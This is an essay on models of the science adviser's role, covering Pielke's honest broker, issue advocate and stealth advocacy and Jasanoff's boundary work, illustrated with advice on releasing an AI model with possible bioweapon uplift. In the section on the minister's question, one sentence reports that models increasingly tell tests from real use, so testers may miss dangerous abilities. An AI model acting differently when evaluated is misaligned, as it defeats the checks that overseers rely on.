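# Honest Broker, Issue Advocate and Boundary Work: Models of the Science Adviser's Role and Their Use in Advice on Catastrophic AI Risk

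## What a science adviser does and why the role is disputed

A science adviser is a person or group that gives a government scientific knowledge to use in its decisions. Advisers summarise research, judge how strong it is, warn of dangers that officials have missed and estimate what a policy would do. Ministers, legislators and judges then decide. Scientists, officials and the scholars who study them have long argued about how far advisers should go beyond the facts, and whether anyone can stop exactly at the facts. Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, describes four roles an adviser can take and asks advisers to choose one openly. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and government at Harvard, holds that the people involved negotiate the line between science and policy as they go, which scholars call boundary work.

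Reillon (2015), in *Scientific advice for policy-makers in the European Union*, sorts science advisers by how close they are to the people they advise. National academies and learned societies sit outside government and mostly choose their own topics. Standing committees, and temporary ones that a ministry sets up for a single problem, have an official mandate but remain independent. Individual advisers work inside government, often informally. No individual knows enough science to cover a whole ministry's business, so much of the job is to pass on and explain what other scientists know.

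Britain has both of the last two kinds. Most ministries employ a chief scientific adviser, whose job includes checking that the evidence the department relies on is sound. The UK government's *Guidance for government chief scientific advisers and their officials* calls this an "independent challenge function". Committees of outside experts advise on subjects ranging from food to road safety. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), members declare their interests, and the chair records any serious disagreement that they cannot resolve. Governments have also set up international panels on problems that cross borders. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Courts also use scientists, as expert witnesses. In the United States the opposing parties usually choose these witnesses, and in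 1993 the Supreme Court asked judges to screen their testimony more actively, as Jasanoff recounts in *Back from the Brink* (2017).

People even disagree about which of these forms a government should have. In 2014 nine health and environment groups asked the incoming president of the European Commission to scrap the post of chief scientific adviser because they said it "concentrates too much influence in one person". Many academics defended the post. The Commission abolished it that year and planned to replace it with a group of advisers.

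Science advisers, whatever form their role takes, do not make the decisions. The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) sets out mutual obligations for advisers and ministers. Advisers should respect the government's democratic mandate and accept that "science is only part of the evidence" ministers must weigh. Ministers should leave advisers free to publish and speak, and should explain publicly why they depart from the advice when they do. Officials drafted these rules in response to the dismissal of David Nutt, the chair of the government's advisory council on drugs, according to the British Ecological Society's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*.

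Reillon observes that in an emergency, when time is short and information scarce, the adviser can in effect become the decision-maker. Before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, which killed 309 people, the members of an official risk committee had concluded that a big earthquake was unlikely. Prosecutors charged them with manslaughter. An appeal court later cleared six of the seven, but the case left scientists elsewhere wondering what they might be held responsible for if they sat on a committee.

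### The linear model

Much everyday talk about science and policy assumes that science must first settle the facts, after which policy follows from them or politicians can choose. Critics call this the linear model. Jonathan Adler's *Devaluing Science*, a review in The New Atlantis of Pielke's book *The Honest Broker*, quotes Pielke on a strong and a weak version of the model. In the strong version, facts "compel certain policy responses". In the weak version, facts do not compel any policy, but politicians must agree on the science before they can reach a consensus and act.

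The idea that science can guide policy appeals to people who agree on little else. Pielke (2010) describes a prominent climate scientist who wrote to him that debates about science can change the science, which can change public opinion, which can change policy. Pielke replied that rival camps in the climate debate all believe this. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) gives another example. In July 2003, two conservative think-tanks published a book that accused mostly liberal causes of distorting science. A month later, Henry Waxman, a liberal congressman, released a report that accused the Bush administration of the same thing. Both sides assumed that science would guide politics well if the other side stopped distorting it.

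The linear model appeals to scientists because it offers them influence without having to take sides, and to politicians because it offers a way to settle a dispute without anyone giving up a value. It is also sometimes right. Adler points out that when there are few options and people broadly share the same values, science can identify the best one. For example, if a town's officials must decide whether to tell people to boil their water, a laboratory test more or less settles the matter, because everyone in the town wants to avoid typhoid.

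Science advice runs into trouble when people want different things. Sarewitz's best example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed American store for highly radioactive waste, where safety depended partly on how fast water seeps through the rock. In the early 1980s hydrologists put the rate at 4 to 10 millimetres a year. Further work cut the estimate to between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, and another twelve years of studies supported it. At that rate the site was dry enough to meet the safety standard. Then, under political pressure, the Department of Energy drilled a tunnel to the depth of the proposed store. Scientists found radioactive isotopes from Cold War bomb tests there, which meant that water had travelled 300 metres down in less than fifty years. Seven outside experts now gave a range of 1 to 30 millimetres a year, and attempts to repeat the isotope analysis produced inconsistent results.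 After twenty years of research, the range of plausible values was some thirty times as wide as the previously accepted one, and the dispute over the site continued.

The research was useful because it showed that a confident estimate was probably wrong. Believers in the linear model would also have expected it to bring the two sides together, but it did not. Sarewitz argues that high stakes draw in more institutions and disciplines, each with its own way of looking at the rock, and that much of what people call uncertainty is the mismatch between these views. He compares this case with the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where the dispute ended with the facts still unsettled. The certified margin was 537 votes, and more than 175,000 ballots were uncounted because machines had read too many votes on them or none. The Supreme Court ended the dispute, and most Americans accepted the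 result without ever agreeing on the true count. Sarewitz chose his cases from among famous controversies, so they don't show how often research ends a dispute, but they are enough to refute the idea that it always does.

### Credibility and legitimacy

At Yucca Mountain, the department that wanted to build the nuclear waste store also paid for the research that had found the site dry. An opponent might have doubted the figures, or accepted them and still objected to who was producing them. The usual names for these complaints come from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), in which the first concerns credibility and the second legitimacy.

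Credibility is whether an audience accepts an adviser's factual claims as scientifically adequate. Legitimacy is whether the audience thinks the advice came from a fair process, run by people with a proper claim to take part, that gave due weight to the interests at stake. A third criterion, salience, is the relevance of the advice to the decision at hand. Credibility and legitimacy both depend on the audience. Farmers in Zimbabwe and members of the US Congress may judge the same report by different standards, and since few of them can check the science, they judge its credibility by who took part, which organisation ran the work and whether that organisation has been right before. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that its work included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective, a complaint about legitimacy that better climate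 models would not have resolved.

Efforts to make a panel seem fairer can make its science seem less credible, and vice versa. If the panel admits more interested parties, more people may think it fair, but some will suspect that politics has biased its science. If it excludes those parties to protect the science, they have grounds to complain that the process is unfair.

An adviser can also be highly credible but have very little legitimacy. In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (2008), another review of Pielke's book, Bruce Smith recalls asking two senior staff members of a congressional science committee, one Republican and one Democrat, whom they turned to most for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist. They explained that a lobbyist who gave them false information would be finished, and that a good one would promptly set out both sides. This is only an anecdote,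 but it shows two people trusting a lobbyist's facts when presumably neither would have let the lobbyist write the committee's official findings.

### The minister's question

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse or through its own behaviour. Governments seek outside advice on it partly because the companies that build the systems know most about them. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, European rules leave developers wide discretion over how they test for biological risks and report the results, which makes companies' findings hard to compare. Governments' own methods can be just as hard to inspect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finished a voluntary testing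 framework in August but had not published it. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also describes an "evidence dilemma": AI improves quickly but evidence about its dangers arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. The report grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it makes no policy recommendations.

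Suppose a minister learns that a new AI model might help someone make a biological weapon. The minister has the legal power to block its release, and asks a science adviser whether the developer may release it. The case is realistic. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

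The minister has asked one question, but it contains at least three, of different kinds.

One is the factual question of how much more a person can do with the model than with an ordinary internet connection. Researchers call this difference "uplift" and can measure it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, working on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 had only the internet, and the other 77 also had the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it, a difference well within chance. Yet the people with AI got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps,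 and when Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biological problems at a computer and found a much larger effect. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. On three of the four task sets that experts also attempted, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The two results are compatible, because answering a hard question about a virus and keeping cells alive in a dish are different skills. An adviser who cited only one would give the minister a badly skewed impression. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date, so its modest result is weak reassurance about new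 models.

The adviser must also predict whether, if the developer releases the model, anyone who wants such a weapon will try to use the model, whether the safeguards will hold against people determined to get round them, and whether a rival would release something similar within months anyway. Experiments can inform some of these predictions, but no trial can reproduce the intentions of a would-be mass murderer. Testing the model has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. The adviser therefore has to estimate probabilities, and another competent adviser may estimate them differently.

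The remaining questions are about values, such as how large a chance of mass death is acceptable for the sake of faster medical research, and whether, when the evidence is incomplete, the developer must show that the model is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous. Two advisers can agree on every fact and forecast and still disagree about release, and another laboratory trial would not resolve their disagreement. Suppose both think that release carries a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, which is an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. One adviser weighs those 100 deaths against the thousands of patients whom new drugs might save, and would allow release. The other would refuse, because they think it wrong to expose a whole population, without its consent, to even a small chance of a disaster on that scale.

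Most people who write about science advice would accept this division in principle, but they disagree over whether an adviser can keep to it in practice. Jasanoff (2017) argues that people who establish facts for public use cannot fully separate them from values. Sarewitz and Pielke (2005), in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, grant that there is no clean separation, but say that admitting it "does not get us very far toward practical alternatives". The minister's adviser faces this difficulty when reporting the trial. "No significant difference" and "possibly a 2.6-fold increase" are both accurate, but a minister who hears only the first will come away with a different impression from one who hears only the second.

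They also disagree over whether advice should widen or narrow the choice. The minister asked for a yes or a no. The adviser could give one, or could point out that the developer might instead release the model with stronger safeguards, only to vetted laboratories, or six months later, and let the minister choose.

They also disagree about whether advocacy makes an adviser less credible. If the adviser spent last year calling for a ban on such models, the minister may wonder whether to trust the adviser's account of the laboratory trial, and the developer certainly will. Pielke worries about scientists who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science. Smith thinks Pielke worries too much, because policymakers assume that everyone who comes to see them has an interest and are not troubled by it.

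## Pielke's four roles and the case for choosing one openly

Pielke wrote *The Honest Broker* (2007), a short book, mainly for working scientists. Its central message, stated in the closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (Pielke, 2007), is that scientists can choose whether, when and how to take part in politics, and that their choice has consequences for science and society as well as for themselves. He came to the subject by hearing scientists and people in politics complain about each other. In a 2023 interview, the Free Mind Podcast's *Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript*, he recalls working as a student among leading ozone researchers, who kept saying that the world would be better if policymakers understood science. He then took a job with the science committee of the House of Representatives, where people wished that scientists understood politics.

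### Where the roles come from

Pielke derives the four roles from two disagreements, one about democracy and one about science.

Pielke names one view of democracy after the American president James Madison. It holds that politics is a contest between interest groups, and that experts take part by using their knowledge to help the group they support. He names another view after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. It holds that the public governs by choosing among options that competing leaders and experts set out, so the expert's task is to explain the options and what would follow from each. Jasanoff, who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2008), suggests "guided democracy" as a better name for this second view, and the name fits, since somebody has to decide which options the public will see.

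The disagreement about science is between the linear model and what Pielke calls the stakeholder model. In the linear model, basic research fills a reservoir of knowledge, applied researchers draw on it, and society eventually benefits. Basic researchers need not think about who will use their work. In the stakeholder model, experts and the people who will use their knowledge educate each other, and the users' needs affect what the experts study.

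Each role combines a view of democracy with a view of science, as Crouzat (2014), in *The Honest Broker*, a French slide summary of the book, lays out:

| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
| **Madison: interest groups compete** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Schattschneider: the public chooses among options** | Science arbiter | Honest broker of policy alternatives |

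A scientist who accepts the linear model and sees politics as a contest of groups can just publish, because the groups will take what they want from the research. One who accepts the model but wants to help the public choose will answer decision-makers' factual questions. Scientists who reject the model have to deal with policy directly, by backing an option if they share Madison's view of democracy or by laying out the options if they share Schattschneider's.

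*Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics* (Pielke, 2012), the online edition of the book's first chapter, explains the roles using the example of a visitor to your town who wants to know where to have dinner. A pure scientist hands over the US government's dietary guidelines and offers no further help. A science arbiter answers whatever the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge. An issue advocate steers the visitor to one favourite restaurant. An honest broker gives information about all the restaurants in town and lets the visitor pick.

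The arbiter and the broker are easy to confuse because both may offer a list. In a 2015 talk reported by the Island Institute, Pielke retold the story with an arbiter who named three or four places that serve lobster on the water, and a broker who gave him a list of restaurants that might be organised by location and cuisine. The arbiter stays within the visitor's question, so if the visitor asked only about lobster, the broker will mention the Thai restaurant up the hill but the arbiter will not. The advocate sent Pielke and his wife to McDonald's, and Pielke wondered whether the man owned shares in the company or had a nephew working there.

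### Four answers to the minister

Each of these people would have a very different conversation with a minister who must decide whether to let a developer release a possibly dangerous AI model.

After running the laboratory trial and publishing the results, the pure scientist would tell the minister's office that the paper is public and that the government can decide what to do with it.

The science arbiter would ask for a different question. "Whether to allow the release isn't a factual matter, so I can't answer that, but I can tell you what we know about whether these systems help beginners. The best laboratory trial suggests that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the true effect could be anything from a slight reduction to more than a 2.5-fold increase. AI helped beginners much more with problems at a computer. The laboratory trial used older models, and nobody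 has repeated it with this model."

The issue advocate would answer the question as the minister put it: "Block it. I can't prove that this model would lead to an attack, and the trial doesn't prove it either. But I don't think faster drug research is worth even a small chance of mass death. An epidemic, unlike a delay, can't be reversed." Another issue advocate, just as open, might tell the minister to allow the release because patients are dying now of diseases that the model could help to cure.

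The honest broker would tell the minister that there are more than two choices. "You could allow the release as planned. Researchers would get the model soonest, but you would be relying on the developer's safeguards. You could restrict it to vetted laboratories, which keeps much of the medical benefit but shuts out small groups and requires someone to do the vetting. You could wait six months and pay for a trial of this particular model, though a rival may release something similar in the meantime. You could refuse the release. You could also make companies that sell synthetic DNA check who is ordering what, which would help no matter which model an attacker used. The best option depends on how much risk you will accept for how much benefit, and that is your decision."

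The arbiter says the least about policy and is the most exact about evidence, but leaves the minister to work out alone what a factor of 1.4 means for the decision. The broker explains what it means and adds a possibility the minister had not thought to ask about. The minister then has to trust the broker's judgment about which options to mention, and needs the time and patience to consider five of them. Jasanoff argues that an adviser sometimes does more good by narrowing the choice.

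### Tornadoes and abortion

Pielke thinks the choice of role should depend on the situation. He asks readers to imagine sitting in an auditorium with fifty other people when somebody shouts that a tornado is coming. The group must decide whether to go down to the basement. Everyone wants to survive, so they need to know where the tornado is, how fast it is moving and how strong it is. He then asks readers to imagine the same group deciding whether to allow abortion in their community. Facts about pregnancy may come up, but no amount of new knowledge will bring the two sides together.

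Pannell (2007), in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, complicates the tornado decision by making the basement fairly safe and adding a proper shelter some distance away. The shelter is completely safe for anyone who reaches it, but the storm would probably kill anyone it caught on the way. A good forecast of the storm's arrival would be extremely valuable, but only because everybody ranks the outcomes in the same order. Pannell also reports Pielke's contrasts between the two kinds of politics. In tornado politics people use information to weigh their options and want complete analysis, whereas in abortion politics they use it to justify a decision they have already made and want selective analysis. Pielke attributes this difference to the issues rather than to a defect in the people, since the same fifty people behave in both ways.

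In *Values* (Pielke, 2012), another of the book's chapters, Pielke separates the two cases by whether people share values and whether uncertainty is low. Crouzat draws the resulting three-step rule as a flow chart, and Pielke put it in words in an April 2007 column, which he later collected in *Pielke's Perspective* (2015).

1. Do people broadly agree on values, and is uncertainty low enough to manage? If both are true, go to step 2. If either is false, go to step 3.
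2. Does the scientist want to guide a particular decision? If so, the role is science arbiter. If not, it is pure scientist.
3. Does the scientist want to reduce the range of choice? If so, the role is issue advocate. If not, it is honest broker.

Step 1 is a demanding test, and Pielke himself says that most political issues fail it. Even people who want the same thing go to step 3 if they cannot tell what their options would lead to, and some of that uncertainty is permanent. Crouzat lists three sources of it that Pielke recognises: chance, processes that change in ways nobody has fully described, and human intentions. The minister's adviser, who must guess what a would-be attacker will do, faces the last of these.

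The rule also explains why Pielke's table includes the linear model, which he rejects. The roles in the linear column suit the uncommon decisions, such as what to do about the tornado, where getting the facts first is enough.

The rule leaves experts at step 3 to choose between advocating and brokering according to what they want to do, and Pielke does not say what they ought to want. It does rule out treating abortion politics as tornado politics, by offering a fact as though it could settle a conflict of values. To follow the rule, experts must recognize which kind of dispute they are in, and Crouzat notes that in practice the two are often mixed. The side with the stronger scientific argument also has a strong incentive to insist that the dispute is about science.

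Decision-makers' circumstances matter too. In the same column, Pielke discusses Al Gore's remark to Congress that if your baby has a fever and the doctor says to intervene, you take action. Pielke replies that parents and doctors deal with each other in several ways. A parent with time to think may want to question the doctor or hear about every treatment, including waiting to see. But if the child is desperately ill, the parent may ask the doctor to do whatever is necessary without further discussion. In that case, an expert who narrows the choice to one option is doing what the decision-maker wants.

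### Stealth issue advocacy

*Pielke's Perspective* defines stealth issue advocacy as an attempt to narrow a decision-maker's options while appearing to give only scientific or technical advice. Pielke takes the term from Robert Lackey of the US Environmental Protection Agency. In the table, stealth advocates belong in the right-hand column but claim to be in the left.

Suppose the minister's adviser says, "The evidence shows that this model is not safe to release." The evidence points to a wide range of possible effects, and whether the model is "safe" depends on how much risk one is willing to accept. So although the statement sounds like arbitration, a minister who takes it at face value adopts the adviser's attitude to risk without being told what it is.

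The missing part is usually an "if". On the Free Mind Podcast, Pielke illustrated this with the common claim that, according to the IPCC, the world must halve its emissions by 2030. The full statement is that the world would need to cut emissions by roughly that much if it wanted a given chance of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees, a target that politicians negotiated. His host then suggested a version in which a scientist says that without the cut we will probably miss the target, that missing it worries them personally for certain reasons, and that they therefore want to stop oil production. Pielke called that "perfectly fine". The policy is no milder than before, but a listener can now accept the forecast and reject the recommendation. The equivalent advice to the minister would be: "If you want to keep the added risk of an attack as low as you can, you should block this model. I think you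 should want that, and here is why."

Pielke argues for choosing a role openly mainly because he thinks disguised advocacy harms both politics and science. In his view, people end up arguing about facts when they really disagree about what to do, and the public comes to see scientific findings as extensions of the scientists' politics.

His longest example is the reception of *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish statistician, argued that environmental problems were less severe than campaigners claimed. In *When scientists politicize science* (Pielke, 2006), he recounts how environmental groups set out to discredit the book, as one might expect, and how several respected scientists joined them. Some threatened its publisher, Cambridge University Press, with a boycott. *Scientific American* ran a set of critical articles under a headline about science defending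 itself against Lomborg. Adler reports in The New Atlantis that Pielke thought a more accurate headline would have described one political perspective defending itself against another, though it would have carried far less authority.

Pielke's best evidence that the quarrel was about politics comes from two subjects on which Lomborg and his critics did discuss policy. They agreed on what to do about forests even though they disagreed about the science. They largely agreed about climate science but still disputed whether the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, was worthwhile. Pielke thinks Lomborg made the same mistake as his opponents by presenting his book as a source of facts on which readers could base their politics. The attack on Lomborg also failed to achieve its aim, since the book's sales quadrupled after the *Scientific American* articles came out.

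The forest and climate cases are good evidence against the linear model, but weaker evidence that Lomborg's critics were advocates in disguise. A specialist who points out scientific errors in a book may care only about the errors. Pielke also cites a 2003 paper in the journal *Climate Research*, which argued that the climate of the twentieth century was unexceptional by the standards of the past thousand years. He writes that many scientists' opinions of the paper correlated perfectly with their opinions of the Kyoto Protocol. That could have an innocent explanation, since someone who is persuaded that recent warming is ordinary has a good reason to oppose an expensive treaty to stop it. Pielke also reports that an editor who published a second version of the paper admitted to following a political agenda, "a bit, anyway", which is harder to excuse.

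Pielke's other main example is the use of intelligence to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration had already adopted a doctrine of preemption, which allows a government to act against a grave threat before it is certain, so the mere possibility that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction could justify a war. But it is hard to win support for a war based on a possibility, so the administration relied on the intelligence instead and overstated it. By Pielke's account, the CIA's information was equivocal, and the administration set up a separate channel of analysis that supplied what it wanted. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. The government had discredited its own intelligence agencies and made it harder to win support for similar decisions later.

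He compares preemption with the precautionary principle in environmental policy, which holds that a serious possible harm can justify action before there is proof. The political camps that favour them tend to dislike each other, but both doctrines are attitudes to uncertain danger, and people can defend either one openly as a judgement about which risks to take. People who want action under either doctrine are tempted to claim more certainty than they have.

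Pielke also argues that when scientists fight political battles, some policy options never get proposed. In the 1980s, while some scientists argued for or against regulating the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying the ozone layer, others invented substitutes, which helped make industry willing to accept regulation. If the inventors had spent their time on the argument, he suggests, it might have gone on much longer. This is speculation, and advocates deserve more credit than he gives them. Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, points out that some firms had begun to phase out the chemicals because of public pressure, and that Greenpeace, an advocacy group, hired engineers to develop an alternative refrigerant.

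Adler broadly sympathises with Pielke but objects that he attributes too much of this to the choices of individual scientists. Under the American Clean Air Act, once the Environmental Protection Agency finds that a pollutant endangers public health, it must regulate, even if the prescribed measures suit the problem poorly. Anyone who dislikes the regulation therefore has to attack the finding. Even if all scientists were as open as Pielke wishes, such a law would still reward people for presenting a policy dispute as a scientific one.

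Pielke has also broadened his idea of stealth advocacy over time. In *Five Modes of Science Engagement* (Pielke, 2015), a blog post, he describes a lunch with two members of the US National Academy of Sciences who wanted only to improve public understanding of their subject, without joining any "side". He thinks this is impossible once an issue is deeply politicised, because the sides already rely on particular scientific claims and one of them will use whatever the expert says. "Stealth advocacy is the result", he writes, and the expert's intent "really doesn't matter". For the same reason, he refuses to add "science communicator" as a fifth legitimate role.

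This is hard to reconcile with the same post's description of a stealth advocate as someone who "seeks to hide" their advocacy, since seeking to hide something requires intent. If intent is irrelevant, a scientist who reports a true and important finding becomes a stealth advocate because of what other people do with it, and the charge no longer implies that the scientist did anything dishonest. It seems better to reserve the term for advisers who present a preference as a finding, whether or not they realize it. The two academy members may instead be naive about how others will use their words, and they could reduce this problem by saying which policies their findings do and do not support.

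### Committees and the Office of Technology Assessment

Pielke calls issue advocacy "a noble calling" and tells his students that he does not care which roles they take up, so long as they avoid the stealthy one. Readers often take him to be recommending instead that every scientist become an honest broker, and naturalsciences.ch's *Model 7*, a Swiss guide for researchers, presents him that way. In *The Most Important Questions for Scientists to Ask About Advocacy*, a summary of a lecture in Germany, Pielke calls it a trivial question whether scientists should advocate, since of course they should, and says the important questions are why, how and with what consequences. He lists causes of his own, including a carbon tax and the reform of FIFA, football's governing body, and says he was advocating for them while helping a National Research Council committee with arbitration and brokering.

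Pielke thinks brokers are scarce. Most experts who take an interest in a decision fall into advocacy, so most political issues already have plenty of advocates, and governments have to make a deliberate effort to get anything else. But governments do not always need a broker. If the advocates together cover all the reasonable options, a minister can learn the choices by listening to each of them. A broker is useful when the advocates have left something out. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a newsletter series that shares its title with the book's closing chapter, Pielke adds that this is especially likely when politics is in gridlock or the subject is highly specialised.

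He also thinks that brokering and arbitration are jobs for committees. Experts disagree about what the science shows, every individual has biases, and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy. A committee with varied members is more likely to notice what each of them would miss. He compares a good committee to a travel website, which lists the available flights and leaves you to choose. Though he may not have intended it, the comparison also shows how a committee could influence the choice, because travel websites have to put the flights in some order and many earn commission.

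Pielke's institutional model of an honest broker is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a small agency that advised the US Congress, according to a review in the journal *Minerva* quoted at length in a blog post, *Honest Brokers and Concern Trolls* (2009). Congress founded the office in 1972 to provide "competent, unbiased information" about the physical, biological, economic, social and political effects of technology, according to an internal staff report, OTA (1993). Its multidisciplinary teams published some 750 reports on subjects from energy to space exploration, by the count of *Governing*, a magazine about state and local government. A typical report identified a range of policies and showed how they related to disagreements over both the science and the politics, but did not end with a recommendation.

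Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. A former member of its staff, writing in Issues in Science and Technology's *Filling the Policy Vacuum Created by OTA's Demise*, said that Congress had lost a vital service just as it was becoming more important. The management writer Peter Drucker had said at the outset that the agency was guaranteed "to be a fiasco", and an interviewee in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* concedes that partisanship arguably did end it. The office lasted 23 years, which is long enough to show that a public body can do this work, but its closure shows that being useful to both parties does not guarantee survival.

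Using a committee does not remove bias. Pielke cites a panel of 32 advisers to the Food and Drug Administration who voted in 2005 on whether three painkillers should be on the market. Ten of them had recently consulted for the drugs' makers. Those ten voted nine to one both to keep Bextra on sale and to let Vioxx return. Without them, the panel would have voted 12 to 8 to withdraw Bextra and 14 to 8 to keep Vioxx off the market. The companies may have hired people who already thought well of the drugs, but even then, choosing different members would have changed the panel's advice.

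Pielke wants panels to be as open about members' politics as they have become about their financial interests. In *When scientists politicize science* he mentions a 2004 National Research Council report that advised against asking prospective panellists about their party or voting record. Yet the panel that wrote the report had equal numbers of members who had served under Republican and Democratic administrations, and he finds it hard to believe that this happened by chance.

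Smith, in Issues in Science and Technology, thinks Pielke contradicts himself. Pielke recommends broadly based committees as a protection against stealth advocacy, yet he accuses the IPCC, which is such a committee, of stealth advocacy. Pielke can answer that a committee needs instructions to set out policy options as well as varied members. He objects that the IPCC describes the climate but does not assess alternative policies, so a politician who wants to know what a finding means for action has to ask an advocate.

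Honest brokering also needs policymakers who want to read about the options. Pielke describes an €18 million European research project on climate policy that ran from 2006 to 2009. When its researchers held their first workshop for policymakers, in January 2008, few of the officials they had hoped to reach took any interest. The European Commission had published its climate package two days earlier, and its officials now wanted support for the policy they had chosen. They later asked the project to study the lowest emissions targets, and the researchers agreed. Eva Lövbrand, who studied the project, observed that new ideas are of little use to officials who are trying to close a debate. Pielke concludes that governments should commit in advance to hearing advice they may not like, and admits that even public-spirited politicians will find this difficult.

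### How well the roles fit real advisers

Pielke calls the roles ideal types and says the real world rarely conforms to them. He doubts that the pure scientist exists at all. His closest example is a new graduate student who has briefly found funding to follow their curiosity, since almost everyone else has to promise a funder that the work will be useful. The other roles describe what a person is doing at a given moment, and most experts move between them.

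Moving between roles can cause trouble. Leon Kass chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics while helping to draft a conservative legislative agenda on cloning and stem cells, and said that the two activities were independent. Rajendra Pachauri called for support for the Kyoto Protocol while chairing the IPCC. Neither man hid his views, so neither quite fits the definition of a stealth advocate. Pielke objects that they were using the authority of a body that was supposed to serve everyone. He therefore thinks openness about one's role is not enough when the role belongs to an office, because the person who holds the office is not free to change roles at will.

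Pielke's most damaging concession is that no one can fully separate facts from values. He quotes Jasanoff, who says the idea that advisers can limit themselves to purely scientific issues "seems fundamentally misconceived". He uses the remark against people who want to confine experts to the facts, but it also counts against the science arbiter in his own table, whose whole job is to answer a factual question and go no further. His defence is that advisers come closer to one type or another and that the differences matter in practice. The adviser who gives the minister the range from the laboratory trial has still chosen which trial to cite and how to word the result, but leaves the minister far freer to decide than the adviser who announces that the model is not safe.

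## Jasanoff's account: the line between science and policy is negotiated

Pielke's science arbiter answers factual questions and leaves the rest to the decision-maker, so somebody has to decide which questions are factual. Jasanoff has spent much of her career studying how governments and their advisers decide this. She builds on the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn's idea of boundary work.

Philosophers have long tried to say what separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if evidence could refute it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) looked instead at how people draw the line in practice. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics, even though philosophers have not agreed on a criterion.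 Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for the way scientists describe science to the public so that some other activity looks unscientific. Scientists have good reason to do this, because people who count as scientists get grants, jobs and a hearing that others do not.

### Tyndall against the clergy and the engineers

Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century, when British scientists had few jobs and little public money. The clergy and the engineers both stood in their way. The clergy had great influence over education, and when cholera or cattle plague struck, the government would ask the Church of England to call a national day of prayer. Tyndall supported a proposal to test whether prayer worked by having the nation pray for the patients of one hospital and comparing death rates before and after,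 but nobody ran the experiment. The engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs, and many Britons believed they had done it without much help from scientists, so they saw little reason to pay for research.

Tyndall defended science against the clergy as useful and empirical, saying that it improved people's lives and that scientists checked their theories against facts. When he argued against the engineers, he said nearly the opposite. He called science theoretical and said that scientists wanted knowledge for its own sake, whereas engineers wanted money and worked by trial and error. He gave the example of a brewer who had learned from experience how to make good beer but could not explain why it went sour, because he did not know why his method worked. Tyndall asked people who demanded practical uses from science what the practical value of the *Iliad* was.

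Gieryn does not think Tyndall was a hypocrite, because science really is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall stressed whichever side helped him against the rival at hand. This approach did not always work. As scientific adviser on lighthouses to the Board of Trade, Tyndall argued that good policy needed more fundamental research, while the engineers were content with what they already knew. The board followed the engineers, and Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882.

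### Boundary work inside government

The lighthouse quarrel was about who had the right to advise on a question. Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, studied similar quarrels in American regulation of chemicals that might cause cancer. Officials, companies and campaigners drew boundaries as eagerly as scientists did, because labelling a question "science" or "policy" influences who will answer it. Jasanoff examined the labels they fought over. "Trans-science" and "science policy" refer to questions that sound scientific but that scientists cannot settle. "Risk assessment" means working out how dangerous something is, and "risk management" means deciding what to do about it. People also disagreed about what counted as "peer review".

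In the 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the main American regulator of pollution and pesticides, presented the same rules as policy or as science depending on who might criticise them. These "cancer principles" were rules for inferring from animal tests that a chemical could cause cancer in people. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, describes how the agency used them in a case against two pesticides made by Velsicol. When the company wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the principles, the agency stressed that they were policy, and so not for scientists to judge. It also asked the judge in the case to accept them as facts, which would have made it harder for Velsicol to dispute them.

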